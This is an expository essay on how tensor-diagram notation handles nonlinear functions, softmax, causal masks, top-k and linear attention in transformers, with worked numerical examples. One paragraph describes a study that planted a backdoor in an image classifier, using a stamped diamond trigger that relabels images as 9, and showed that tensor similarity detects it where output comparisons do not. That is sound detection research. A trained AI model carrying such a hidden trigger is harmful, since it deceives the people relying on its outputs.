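# Top-k selection, masking and other discrete operations in neural networks, and how they are analysed and trained

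## What an exact linear-algebra account of a network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In most of its steps, the network multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on the sums. Other steps remove entries from a vector. The top-k operator compares the entries, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Some large language models use it to select which of their parts will process a given word. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, build it into the models they use to study other networks. A causal mask removes entries by position rather than size, so that the processing of a word can't draw on later words.

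If a network consists only of sums of products, linear algebra gives its whole behaviour exactly from the weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) states that tensor diagrams, a graphical notation for such sums, are exact for multilinear operations, but that nonlinearities, masking and discrete operations such as top-k "require ad hoc extensions".

### Tensors and contraction

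Here, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a 2 × 2 × 2 array has three and holds eight numbers. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, notes that, strictly speaking, tensors are abstract multilinear maps, and that the two definitions agree once a basis is chosen. A tensor with N indices, each taking d values, contains d^N numbers, so large tensors are usually represented only implicitly, by smaller tensors and a rule for combining them.

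The recipe is contraction: multiply tensors along a shared index and sum over that index. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case. For a slightly less familiar one, take the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1) and the matrix M with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), and contract a with the first index of M and b with the second:

Σ a_i M_ij b_j = (1×1×2) + (1×0×1) + (2×3×2) + (2×1×1) = 16

In code this is one line, `einsum('i,ij,j->', a, M, b)`. The common numerical libraries include einsum, which is short for Einstein summation. Its string argument lists the indices of each input, and the function sums over every index that does not appear to the right of the arrow.

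Roger Penrose introduced a way of drawing tensor contractions in 1971. Each tensor is a shape with one leg per index, and a line joining two legs means a contraction. The example above is a row of three shapes, a, M and b, with no unjoined legs, so the result is a single number. Entrywise multiplication can also be drawn, using the copy tensor, whose entries are 1 where all indices are equal and 0 elsewhere. Contracting a three-index copy tensor with a and b gives the vector whose entries are a_i b_i.

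Contractions are multilinear, meaning they are linear in each input when the others are held fixed. If a contraction of a and b equals 16, doubling either one gives 32 and doubling both gives 64. Transformers constantly use the same vector x for both inputs, which makes the result a quadratic polynomial in x rather than a linear function.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Taylor diagrams a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose stream holds 768 numbers per token. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into logits, one score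 for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several parallel heads, 12 in this GPT-2. At every position, a head multiplies the stream vector x by three matrices to get a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, usually divided by a constant. The dot product equals x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which has the same form as the worked example. The causal mask removes the scores for later positions. Softmax then exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each result by their total, so scores of 0 and 1 become weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The head uses these weights, called its attention pattern A, to compute a weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to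 the stream.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) acts on each token separately. One matrix expands the stream vector (fourfold in GPT-2), a nonlinear function changes each entry, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original size. Before each layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the entries with learned numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that every step of layer normalisation except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

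A loss measures how badly the network predicted, and the gradient collects the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. The chain rule computes these derivatives by multiplying the derivatives of successive operations, so an operation with derivative zero passes no signal back to the weights before it.

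Two more components contain a selection step. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder produces a code that is mostly zeros, and each entry of the code, called a latent, multiplies one dictionary direction. An expert layer replaces one MLP with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs, usually weighted by the scores.

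### Four properties

An exact account of a network, or of part of one, provides the following.

1. One may carry out the contractions in any order and get the same result.
2. The output splits into a sum of terms, one for each path from input to output.
3. The derivative with respect to one tensor is whatever remains of the diagram after removing that tensor.
4. The weights alone settle whether two networks compute the same function, and give a measure of how far apart they are.

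A network of two linear layers can be computed in two orders. Let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), let W₂ have rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and let the input be x = (1, 2). Applying the layers in sequence gives W₁x = (3, 4) and then W₂(3, 4) = (4, 6). Multiplying the matrices first gives W₂W₁, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 2), which also maps x to (4, 6). The second order is more interesting because it produces a complete summary of the network without needing an input.

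Programmers relied on Property 1 for years, but according to *The Syntax and Semantics of einsum* (2025), nobody had formally proved the rules for rewriting einsum expressions. The paper proves commutativity, associativity and distributivity, along with rules for nesting one expression inside another. The order of contraction doesn't change the result, but it does change how much computation and memory are needed. An appendix to *PLEIADES* (2024), a paper on networks for data that unfold in time, considers the matrix product ABC and contracts A and C first. These matrices share no index, so the intermediate result has four indices. With 768 × 768 matrices, it contains about 348 billion numbers, compared with 589,824 if A and B are multiplied first. Finding the most efficient order for a large network of tensors is NP-hard, as Taylor notes, although simple rules of thumb usually do well enough.

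For property 2, let each layer add its result to its input, as the residual stream does. The output is then (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

x + W₁x + W₂x + W₂W₁x = (1, 2) + (3, 4) + (2, 2) + (4, 6) = (10, 14)

Each term is the contribution of one route through the network, which can skip both layers, pass through only the first, pass through only the second, or pass through both. The four terms sum exactly to the output, and the route through both layers contributes exactly 4 of the 10 in the first output.

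Property 3 is easiest to check on the version without the additions, whose first output is 4. Removing W₁ leaves W₂ on one side of the hole and x on the other, so the derivative of output i with respect to the entry of W₁ in row j and column k is (W₂)_ij times x_k. For the first output and the bottom right entry of W₁, this is 1 × 2 = 2. Raising that entry from 2 to 3 raises the output from 4 to 6, as predicted, and because the output is linear in that entry, the prediction would hold for a change of any size. Taylor requires the tensors to be independent, not copies or functions of one another. If W₁ and W₂ were the same matrix, the derivative would be the sum of two terms, one for each hole, and the output would no longer be linear in that matrix.

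Swapping the two hidden units of the plain network illustrates property 4. W₁ then has rows (0, 2) and (1, 1), and W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). The swap changes neither the product nor the function, but the old and new W₂ have a cosine similarity (the standard measure of alignment, 1 for the same direction) of zero. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry therefore fails to show that the two networks compute the same function, but comparing their contractions does show this.

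*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extended this to deep networks. Its tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between the tensors that represent two whole networks, after removing differences that cannot affect the output. For instance, when the same x enters a matrix M on both sides, M and its transpose give the same result. The score is 1 if and only if the two functions agree up to a positive factor. Property 1 makes the calculation practical, because one can contract the two networks against each other layer by layer without building the enormous full tensors.

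Comparing networks by their outputs on test data can miss a backdoor, as an experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images and those images relabelled as 9. Comparisons that used only clean images or raw weight matrices missed the change. Tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. A score of 1 means that two networks compute the same function, but lower scores also depend on how inputs are weighted, here as if they followed a Gaussian distribution. A larger limitation is that the method needs a network whose activation functions and softmax have been replaced by multiplications. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that no tractable measure of this kind exists for ordinary networks.

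### The path expansion of an attention-only transformer

Elhage and colleagues applied property 2 to real, if small, language models. They trained transformers with attention layers and no MLPs, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the equations. With no layers at all the model is the matrix W_U W_E, which can only predict the next token from the present one. With one attention layer it is a product of three factors, in which A ⊗ W means that A mixes information across positions while W acts on the vector at each position:

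(Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Here h runs over the heads, Id is the identity and W_OV^h is the product of head h's output and value matrices. Multiplying out gives a sum over paths:

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. In each of the other terms, W_U W_OV^h W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which makes about 2.5 billion entries. It shows how attending to a given token changes the logit of every possible next token. A second table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, contains the attention scores between pairs of tokens.

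One can read behaviour, including errors, from these tables without running the model. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table stores which tokens attend to "keep" and another stores what "keep" then predicts, so the head cannot represent the three words jointly. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently.

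A second layer multiplies the number of paths, as in the numerical example. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. Each of those 144 paths behaves like a single head with attention pattern A^h₂ A^h₁ and matrix W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so twelve such layers would give 13¹², or about 23 trillion. The expansion is still exact at that size, but it is useful only if a few paths account for most of the output, which has to be tested empirically.

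Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length through the attention heads reduced the loss of a two-layer model. They first ran the model and recorded all attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path contributed. In each later run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run, which included paths through one more head. The drop in loss between runs measured the contribution of the newly included paths. Paths through two heads contributed little in this model, though this may not hold in larger ones.

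Attention scores can also be expanded into sums. A second-layer score is a contraction of W_QK with two copies of the residual stream, each of which is a sum over first-layer paths. One term in the expanded score accounts for what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In that term, a first-layer head has shifted each key by one position, so a token's key describes the token before it. The query therefore matches the position just after the earlier occurrence, which holds the token to copy.

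The logits are a linear function of the tokens when every attention pattern A^h is fixed at the values it took on some input. The patterns come from a softmax, and the softmax of a sum does not split into a sum of softmaxes, so the attention scores can be expanded into separate terms but the patterns cannot. MLPs are a bigger problem, because the exact expansion can go only as far as the input of the first MLP's nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

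## Nonlinear functions and how tensor diagrams are extended to hold them

ReLU, one of the simplest nonlinear functions in use, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. (GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother variant.) Suppose two paths through a network contribute 2 and −3 to the same entry, and ReLU is applied to the sum. ReLU(2 + (−3)) is 0, while ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2, so the output isn't the sum of what each path would produce alone. Contributions measured by deleting each path don't sum to the output either. Deleting the first path leaves the output at 0 and deleting the second raises it to 2, so the measured contributions are 0 and −2, which sum to −2.

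The other properties of an exact account fail too. Suppose the earlier two-layer network, where W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) and W₂ has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), has a ReLU between its layers. For x = (1, 2), the hidden values are 3 and 4, so ReLU changes nothing and the merged matrix W₂W₁ still gives the right output, (4, 6). For x = (1, −2), the hidden values are −1 and −4, so the network outputs (0, 0), but the merged matrix gives (−4, −2). At this input, the derivative of the first output with respect to the bottom right entry of W₁ is 0, although changing that entry from 2 to −1 raises the output from 0 to 2. Multiplying the weights together is also no longer a way to compare networks. With a single hidden unit, the weights 1 and 1 have the same product as −1 and −1, but for an input of 2 the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.

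### Polynomials and other functions

Squaring isn't additive either, since (2 + (−3))² is 1 while 2² + (−3)² is 13. But multiplying out the square gives 4 − 6 − 6 + 9 = 1, which is again an exact sum, with one term for each ordered pair of paths. The number of terms is therefore squared too, so the 169 paths of the two-layer attention-only transformer described above give 28,561 terms.

A contraction can represent a square only if the input appears in it twice. For example, joining two copies of x = (1, 2) to a copy tensor gives the entrywise square, (1, 4). Despite its name, the copy tensor doesn't duplicate x. Contracting one of its legs with x gives a diagonal matrix with 1 and 2 on the diagonal, whereas two copies of x side by side form the outer product, with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). No fixed tensor can produce the outer product from a single x, because doubling x doubles any contraction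 that contains it once but quadruples the outer product. Taylor points out that tensor notation comes from quantum physics, where it allows no nonlinear operations, "not even copying", and that taking products between copies amounts to raising a tensor to a power.

A diagram with n copies of x joined to fixed tensors computes a polynomial whose terms all have degree n. Appending a constant entry of 1 to x, as Taylor does for biases, also allows terms of lower degree. So if copying is allowed, the functions that finite tensor diagrams can compute are exactly the polynomials.

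ReLU isn't a polynomial, because a polynomial in one variable has only finitely many zeros unless it is zero everywhere, and ReLU is zero for every negative number but not for positive ones. Softmax isn't a polynomial either. Given the scores 0 and t, it assigns the second position a weight of e^t / (1 + e^t), which rises with t but stays between 0 and 1, and a polynomial that isn't constant is unbounded. Dividing a vector by its norm isn't polynomial for the same reason, since each entry of the result varies but stays between −1 and 1. A polynomial can approximate any of these functions over a limited range, but no finite tensor reproduces them for all real inputs.

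If the set of inputs is finite, however, a tensor can store the output for each one. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so in principle one enormous tensor could describe its whole behaviour. For GPT-2, which accepts up to 1,024 tokens, the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits. Such a tensor would also not show how the network computes its outputs.

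*A diagrammatic view of differential equations in physics* (2022) observes that most equations of mathematical physics, even nonlinear ones, are multilinear in the unknown functions and their derivatives, so they fit diagrams built on tensor products. But the sine-Gordon equation contains the sine of an unknown function, so it may need diagrams whose boxes stand for arbitrary functions.

### Taylor's bubbles

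Taylor's extension is a closed curve, or "bubble", drawn around part of a diagram and labelled with a function. To evaluate W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function, one first contracts x with W₁ inside the bubble, which gives a vector. Applying σ to this vector gives an ordinary tensor, which replaces the bubble and its contents and can then be contracted with W₂. In a deeper network, this whole diagram lies inside the next layer's bubble, so one has to work from the innermost bubble outwards. The tensors inside one bubble can still be contracted in any order, but they cannot be contracted with anything outside it until the function has been applied.

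In Taylor's diagram of GPT-2, pink marks where a block copies the residual stream and green marks the nonlinear functions, because einsum can express neither. In an attention block, contracting the queries with the keys leaves a tensor with three legs, for the head, the position that attends and the position it attends to. A bubble around this tensor represents the rescaling, the causal mask and softmax. The MLP block has a bubble for GELU between its two matrices. Each of the 12 layers also has two layer normalisations, and one more follows the last layer, so GPT-2 has 49 nonlinear stages between its input and its logits.

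Knowing where the barriers lie has practical uses. Dborin, in *Tensor Network Attention*, draws a dotted line around softmax and uses it to work out which matrices an engineer may merge. The main example is multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to reduce the memory that a model needs while it generates text. An ordinary transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which for a model of GPT-2's dimensions (12 heads with 64 numbers each) means 2 × 12 × 64 = 1,536 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's version computes keys and values from one shorter vector c. If positional information is left aside, the score between a query vector c_Q and a stored vector c is

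c_Q (W_Q W_Kᵀ) cᵀ

Both matrices lie on the same side of the softmax, so one can multiply them in advance and store only c. W_V and W_O both come after the softmax and can be merged in the same way. Merging W_V with W_Q or W_K would cross the dotted line and change the function.

Taylor also uses the notation for the path expansion of a two-layer attention-only model, treating each layer as a whole rather than head by head. The second layer's queries, keys and values can each come from the original input or from the first layer's output, which gives eight terms. The direct path and the first layer's own output bring the total to ten. He notes that the expansion is "not technically true as written", because softmax doesn't act independently on each term of a sum.

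For example, suppose two paths each contribute a score of 0 to one position and 1 to another. The combined scores are 0 and 2, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. Applying softmax to each path separately gives about 0.27 and 0.73 both times, and adding the two results gives 0.54 and 1.46. These sums can't be attention weights, because they total 2 rather than 1.

Taylor calls the functions in the attention bubble "pretty linear", which is true of softmax only when the scores are nearly equal. If two scores differ by t, a straight-line approximation puts the larger weight at 0.5 + t/4. For t = 1 this gives 0.75, against a true value of 0.73, but for t = 4 it gives 1.5, against 0.98. Heads that pick out a single position, such as induction heads, need large differences. Taylor's numerical check of an induction head uses vectors of 768 random numbers between 0 and 1, for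 which a matching pair scores about 256 on average and a non-matching pair about 192. At a difference of 64, softmax behaves almost like a selection and a linear approximation is useless, so the expansion is least reliable for some of the heads that people most want to explain with it.

### Barbiero's labelled nodes

Barbiero draws a nonlinear function as a node on the line between two tensors, labelled, for example, "softmax". An ordinary tensor diagram has no direction, so one can evaluate the row a, M, b from either end. But a ReLU has an input and an output, so Barbiero colours the input node grey and reads the diagram from left to right or top to bottom. He copies a tensor by branching all its legs.

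In his diagram of attention, the tensor of token vectors branches into three copies. The copy for queries keeps the token index t, while the copies for keys and values get a new index t_p, which distinguishes the attending token from the tokens it attends to. The softmax node is between the contraction that produces the scores and the one that combines the values.

Each contraction corresponds to an einsum call and each labelled node to some other function call, so a diagram can be translated directly into code. Barbiero translates a diagram of Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, into 33 lines. The notation also shows which parts of an input a nonlinear function mixes. In a neural additive model, for example, each feature passes through its own small network, and the model then sums the results. In the diagram, the feature index stays open until after the last nonlinear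 function, which shows that the features' contributions add exactly, however nonlinear each one is.

The labels give less information about the functions. In the Steerling-8B diagram, the sigmoid, softmax and top-k all appear as named nodes, though the sigmoid treats every entry separately, softmax rescales entries against one another, and top-k compares them and discards most. Readers must already know each function to tell how they may manipulate the diagram around its node. Barbiero concedes that "ad hoc extensions" are needed, which include both his own nodes and Taylor's bubbles, but he doesn't explain what would make an extension not ad hoc.

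### A test for ad hoc extensions

Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Anatomy of Attention* that without a system of rewriting rules, people have to step outside a notation to reason about what they have drawn in it. On this view, an extension is ad hoc if it specifies how to evaluate a diagram but not which other diagrams are equal to it. Plain tensor diagrams are not ad hoc, because one can bend their lines, regroup their contractions and fuse neighbouring copy tensors without changing the result.

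Nonlinear functions can pass the test. No valid rule could split a ReLU across a sum, since ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) can differ, but other equalities do hold. For example, swapping two entries of a vector and then applying ReLU gives the same result as applying ReLU and then swapping. Exchanging the two hidden units of the small network, along with their weights, therefore leaves its function unchanged even with a ReLU in the middle.

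Barbiero's nodes allow a diagram to be translated into code, which is valuable but doesn't establish when two diagrams describe the same function. Chiang, Rush and Barak's *Named Tensor Notation* (2021) replaces numbered indices with names such as "head" or "position", so that a formula can specify the axis along which softmax normalises. This removes an ambiguity, but Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, who compare seven notations, including their own, in *Graphical einops* (2026), find no proof rules in this one. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) has since worked on the problem for einsum. It criticises one earlier formalisation for lacking rewriting rules, and another for lacking machine-checked proofs and ignoring how einsum interacts with other operations.

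In *Neural Circuit Diagrams*, Abbott (2024) designed diagrams to show both the axes of each tensor and the free movement of data between operations. Abbott left out the underlying category theory (the mathematics of how maps compose) to reach more machine learning researchers. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri rate the diagrams' rules as informal, but Barbiero mentions that Abbott and Zardini later used the diagrams to derive memory-efficient algorithms for attention.

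Taylor gives one rule for bubbles, to contract the inside first, and it only restricts how a diagram can be manipulated. According to *Category Theory for Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022), Penrose and Wolfgang Rindler had earlier drawn a bubble around a tensor to mark its derivative. *Diagrammatic Differentiation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2021) later defined bubbles formally for arbitrary nonlinear operators on matrices. The paper calls some bubbles well-behaved, meaning that a bubble around two composed maps equals the composition of two separate bubbles. ReLU is not well-behaved. Composing the 1 × 1 matrices −1 and −1 gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU to each matrix first gives 0 × 0 = 0.

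Every differentiable bubble has a chain rule, so part of the earlier account still holds. The derivative of W₂σ(W₁x) with respect to an entry of W₁ is still what remains after removing that entry's tensor, but now multiplied by the slope of σ at the corresponding hidden value. In the ReLU network above, the slope is 1 for x = (1, 2), so the derivative is still 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. For x = (1, −2), the slope is 0 and so is the derivative. The rule is exact at a point but doesn't give the effect of large changes to a weight. *Functorial String Diagrams for Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2021) uses labelled frames, much like bubbles, to turn a diagram of a function step by step into one that computes its gradient, with x² + x as a worked example.

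### Diagrams that allow copying

Tensor diagrams have no natural place for nonlinear functions, so bubbles were added to hold them. Two vectors drawn side by side in a tensor diagram stand for their outer product, and a product doesn't contain enough information to apply a function such as ReLU to only one of its factors. For example, 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1, but applying ReLU to the first factor gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

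Placing two vectors side by side can instead mean having both of them, 1,536 numbers in all. Flowcharts of programs use this second reading, which allows a box to contain any function. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri cite a theorem, published by Thomas Fox in 1976, that a notation where all data can be copied and discarded must use the second reading. This is why tensor diagrams and flowcharts have been hard to combine.

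String diagrams with copying belong to the flowchart tradition. In these diagrams, applying any function and then copying the result is the same as copying the input and applying the function to each copy, and a function whose output is unused can be deleted. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) works in a setting where each map f from A to B also has a reverse derivative, which takes a point of A and a vector in B and returns a vector in A. For smooth functions, this is the gradient computation used in training. Reverse derivatives satisfy seven axioms, including the chain rule, which *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) draws as a diagram. Boolean circuits, whose values are only 0 and 1, also have reverse derivatives, so the approach covers some discrete functions. ReLU has a corner at 0, so strictly speaking it falls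 outside the smooth case.

These diagrams work for gradients but are less useful for comparing networks. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), a survey, remarks that researchers had drawn the paired forward and backward maps of gradient-based learning without investigating which basic boxes and equations would generate all such diagrams.

Khatri and colleagues also use diagrams with copying, and present two kinds of rewriting. The first replaces a box that could learn any function with a particular function, which is how they derive the transformer's attention from an older design. Because the two sides of such a step aren't equal, it can record how designs are related but can't prove that two networks compute the same function. That may be why Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, who both worked on the earlier paper, now list it as having no proof rules. The second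 kind preserves the function. If the exponential in softmax is replaced with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ transforms queries and keys separately, the exponential no longer separates the scores from the values in the diagram. One can then combine the keys with the values first and bring in the queries last, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Dividing by the total is still necessary, but can be done at the end. This reordering depends on the change to the model, and no notation could allow it for the original softmax.

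*Graphical einops* comes closest to a full set of rules. It encloses wires in tubes, one for each axis of a tensor, so that the outlines form a tensor diagram and the wires inside form a flowchart. Its central rule, which generalises the ReLU example above, is that a function acting on each entry separately commutes with any reordering, repetition or removal of entries. A fixed procedure decides whether two diagrams made only of such functions and rearrangements are equal. It slides all the functions outwards, then compares which input entry each output entry came from.

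This procedure leaves contractions and softmax in place, and nothing can be moved past them without a rule declared for that purpose, such as the rule that softmax commutes with reordering. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri claim that equality remains decidable after adding any finite set of declared rules, but a note to their comparison of notations excludes sums and softmax from the guarantee, which leaves out most of what a transformer computes. Top-k would also need declared rules. It commutes with reordering as long as no two entries tie, but the rule for functions that act on each entry separately doesn't apply, because whether top-k keeps an entry depends on all the others.

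## In what sense the causal mask is linear

Taylor remarks in passing that the mask in an attention layer "is linear", while Barbiero lists masking among the operations that tensor diagrams can't express without an extension. Both are right, because only one of the two ways to write a causal mask is a contraction.

### Multiplying by zero and adding minus infinity

Let S be the matrix of attention scores, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it could attend to. Let C be a matrix of the same size, with 1 where the column's token is the row's own token or an earlier one, and 0 elsewhere. For three tokens, C has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The entrywise product C∘S replaces the scores of later tokens with 0. Since C is the same for every input, this operation is linear in S. One can draw it without extending the notation, using one copy tensor for the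 row index and another for the column index. In code it is `einsum('ij,ij->ij', C, S)`, and Barbiero's table of basic operations includes the same product for vectors.

Multiplying the scores elementwise by C doesn't work if softmax comes next, however. Suppose the exponentials of the scores have rows (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 1), so that the first row of S is (0, ln 2, ln 3). The multiplication turns this row into (0, 0, 0). Softmax then gives each token a weight of 1/3, because e⁰ is 1, although the first token should see only itself. In the second row, the third token should be hidden but still gets a weight of 0.2.

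Programmers therefore usually add a matrix M, which is 0 at visible positions and −∞ at hidden ones. Barbiero's code for Steerling-8B does this in one line, just before the softmax. Minus infinity is not a real number, so S + M is not a matrix of real numbers and no contraction can produce it. The expression has a meaning only because softmax follows and the exponential of a number tends to 0 as the number falls towards −∞:

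softmax(S + M)_ij = C_ij exp(S_ij) / Σ_k C_ik exp(S_ik)

Everything on the right is an ordinary number. In the example, C∘exp(S) has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 1), which sum to 1, 4 and 4. Dividing each row by its sum gives the attention pattern, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

The linear mask that Taylor has in mind does exist, but it belongs inside softmax, between the exponential and the division, and it is linear in exp(S), not in S. Applying it after the division causes a different error, in which information about a later token leaks through the denominator. Softmax over the whole second row gives (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), and multiplying by C leaves 1/6 and 1/2. These weights still depend on the hidden token, since raising its exponential from 2 to 6 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing the masked row by its sum removes the leak and gives 0.25 and 0.75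 again. A similar leak can occur when a selection step ranks tokens at different positions against one another.

Some code uses a large finite number in place of infinity. For example, Taylor's numerical check of an induction head subtracts 100,000 from the masked scores. In exact arithmetic, subtracting any finite number leaves the masked tokens with some attention weight. Subtracting only 10 in the example would make the first token give about 0.02% of its attention to later tokens. With 100,000, the remaining weight is normally too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero.

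Wang-Maścianica and Khatri give rules for handling −∞ in a diagram. An entry of −∞ becomes 0 when it passes through softmax, and the 0 then adds nothing to a sum. They use such rules to prove that masked attention equals unmasked attention computed separately for each token over the tokens visible to it. The second row above, for example, is an ordinary softmax over two tokens with exponentials 1 and 3. One could get the same result without a mask by giving the first token the list [a], the second [a, b] and the third [a, b, c].

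This result holds for any mask that does not depend on the scores, and it explains several shortcuts that engineers already used. They can pack several short documents into one sequence, separate them with a mask, and get exactly the same results as processing each document alone. Prompts with the same opening can share the computation for that opening. By the test in the previous section, a mask with these rules is no longer an ad hoc extension.

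### What masking does to the rank

Even in its linear form, the mask destroys the low rank of the score matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. A matrix of low rank is a product of two thin matrices, so using it can take much less computation.

Linear attention depends on this. It replaces the exponential of a score with a product φ(q)·φ(k), as described in the previous section. Let the rows of Q and K contain the transformed queries and keys, and the rows of V the values. Without a mask, and ignoring the division, the output is (QKᵀ)V, which equals Q(KᵀV) because matrix multiplication is associative. For 1,024 tokens with 64 numbers in each query, key and value, the first grouping takes about 134 million multiplications and the second about 8.4 million.

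With the causal mask C, the output is (C∘QKᵀ)V, which cannot be regrouped as Q(KᵀV). For example, if three tokens have queries and keys all equal to 1 and values 1, 2 and 4, QKᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix of ones, which has rank 1. Masking turns it into C, which has rank 3, and the outputs are 1, 3 and 7. Q(KᵀV) instead gives 7 for every token, because KᵀV sums over all three positions before the mask can be applied.

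The rank of QKᵀ is at most the number of entries in a key, but masking can raise it as high as the number of tokens. If the masked matrix for 1,024 tokens has full rank, any query and key vectors that reproduce it need at least 1,024 entries each. With vectors that long, multiplying the keys and values first no longer saves computation.

By the same argument, a causal attention pattern in ordinary attention always has full rank, because it is triangular and every token gives itself some weight, which makes all the diagonal entries positive. The pattern in the three-token example has determinant 1 × 0.75 × 0.25, which is not zero. Taylor describes attention patterns as low-rank matrices, but this is true of the scores before the mask, whose rank in a GPT-2 head is at most 64, and not of the pattern itself. A trained head's pattern may still be close to a low-rank matrix, but this has to be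 measured.

### Running sums and blocks

Although the brackets can't move, masked linear attention is still a contraction. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write it as a single contraction of four tensors:

Y_tp = Σ_s Σ_n Q_tn K_sn V_sp C_ts

Here t is the attending token, s is the token it attends to, and n and p index the entries of keys and values. We can still contract the four tensors in any order, and all the other properties of an exact account also hold. The bilinear attention discussed later, which has no softmax, can include the mask in the same way. Only the rule for moving brackets in a product of matrices failed above, because it does not cover entrywise products.

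The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. One possible order is to multiply each key by its own value without summing over the tokens, then apply C, and finally multiply by the queries. For an arbitrary mask of this size, applying C would take about 4.3 billion multiplications, far more than the ordinary method. But for the causal mask, applying C means computing a running total, as when (1, 2, 4) became (1, 3, 7), which takes only about 4 million additions.

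Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, had already built a model on this running total. For each new token i, it updates a matrix H and a vector z:

H_i = H_{i−1} + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ  
z_i = z_{i−1} + φ(k_i)

The output is φ(q_i)ᵀH_i divided by φ(q_i)ᵀz_i. In the example above, z takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so the normalised outputs are 1, 1.5 and about 2.33. For a head of this size, H and z together contain 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers, however long the text becomes. An ordinary head stores 128 numbers per token, so it exceeds that total from the 33rd token. Katharopoulos and colleagues report performance similar to ordinary transformers on image generation and speech recognition, and up to 4,000 times faster generation of very long sequences.

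The running total applies the causal mask exactly, but it does not reproduce softmax exactly. The φ that reproduces the exponential has infinitely many entries, so Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple positive function instead.

A running total also has to be computed token by token, whereas the processors used for AI are fastest at large matrix multiplications. Dao and Gu avoid this problem by using the low rank that remains in parts of the masked matrix. Any rectangular block of C that lies entirely on or below the diagonal contains only ones, so it has rank 1. The matching block of C∘QKᵀ is the same as in QKᵀ, so its rank is at most the number of entries in a key. Mathematicians call a matrix semiseparable if the ranks of its lower blocks are limited in this way. The full matrix may have rank 1,024 even though each of these blocks has rank 64 or less.

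Another method divides the 1,024 tokens into 16 blocks of 64 and computes the masked scores directly within each block. To include the earlier tokens, it computes KᵀV once per block, adds up the results for all earlier blocks, and multiplies the current block's queries by the sum. This takes about 17 million multiplications, twice as many as the running total but an eighth as many as the ordinary method, and nearly all of them are part of matrix products. Dao and Gu used this algorithm in Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrence. They report that it ran 2 to 8 times faster than the optimised code for the first Mamba. They also report that it became faster than a fast implementation of softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

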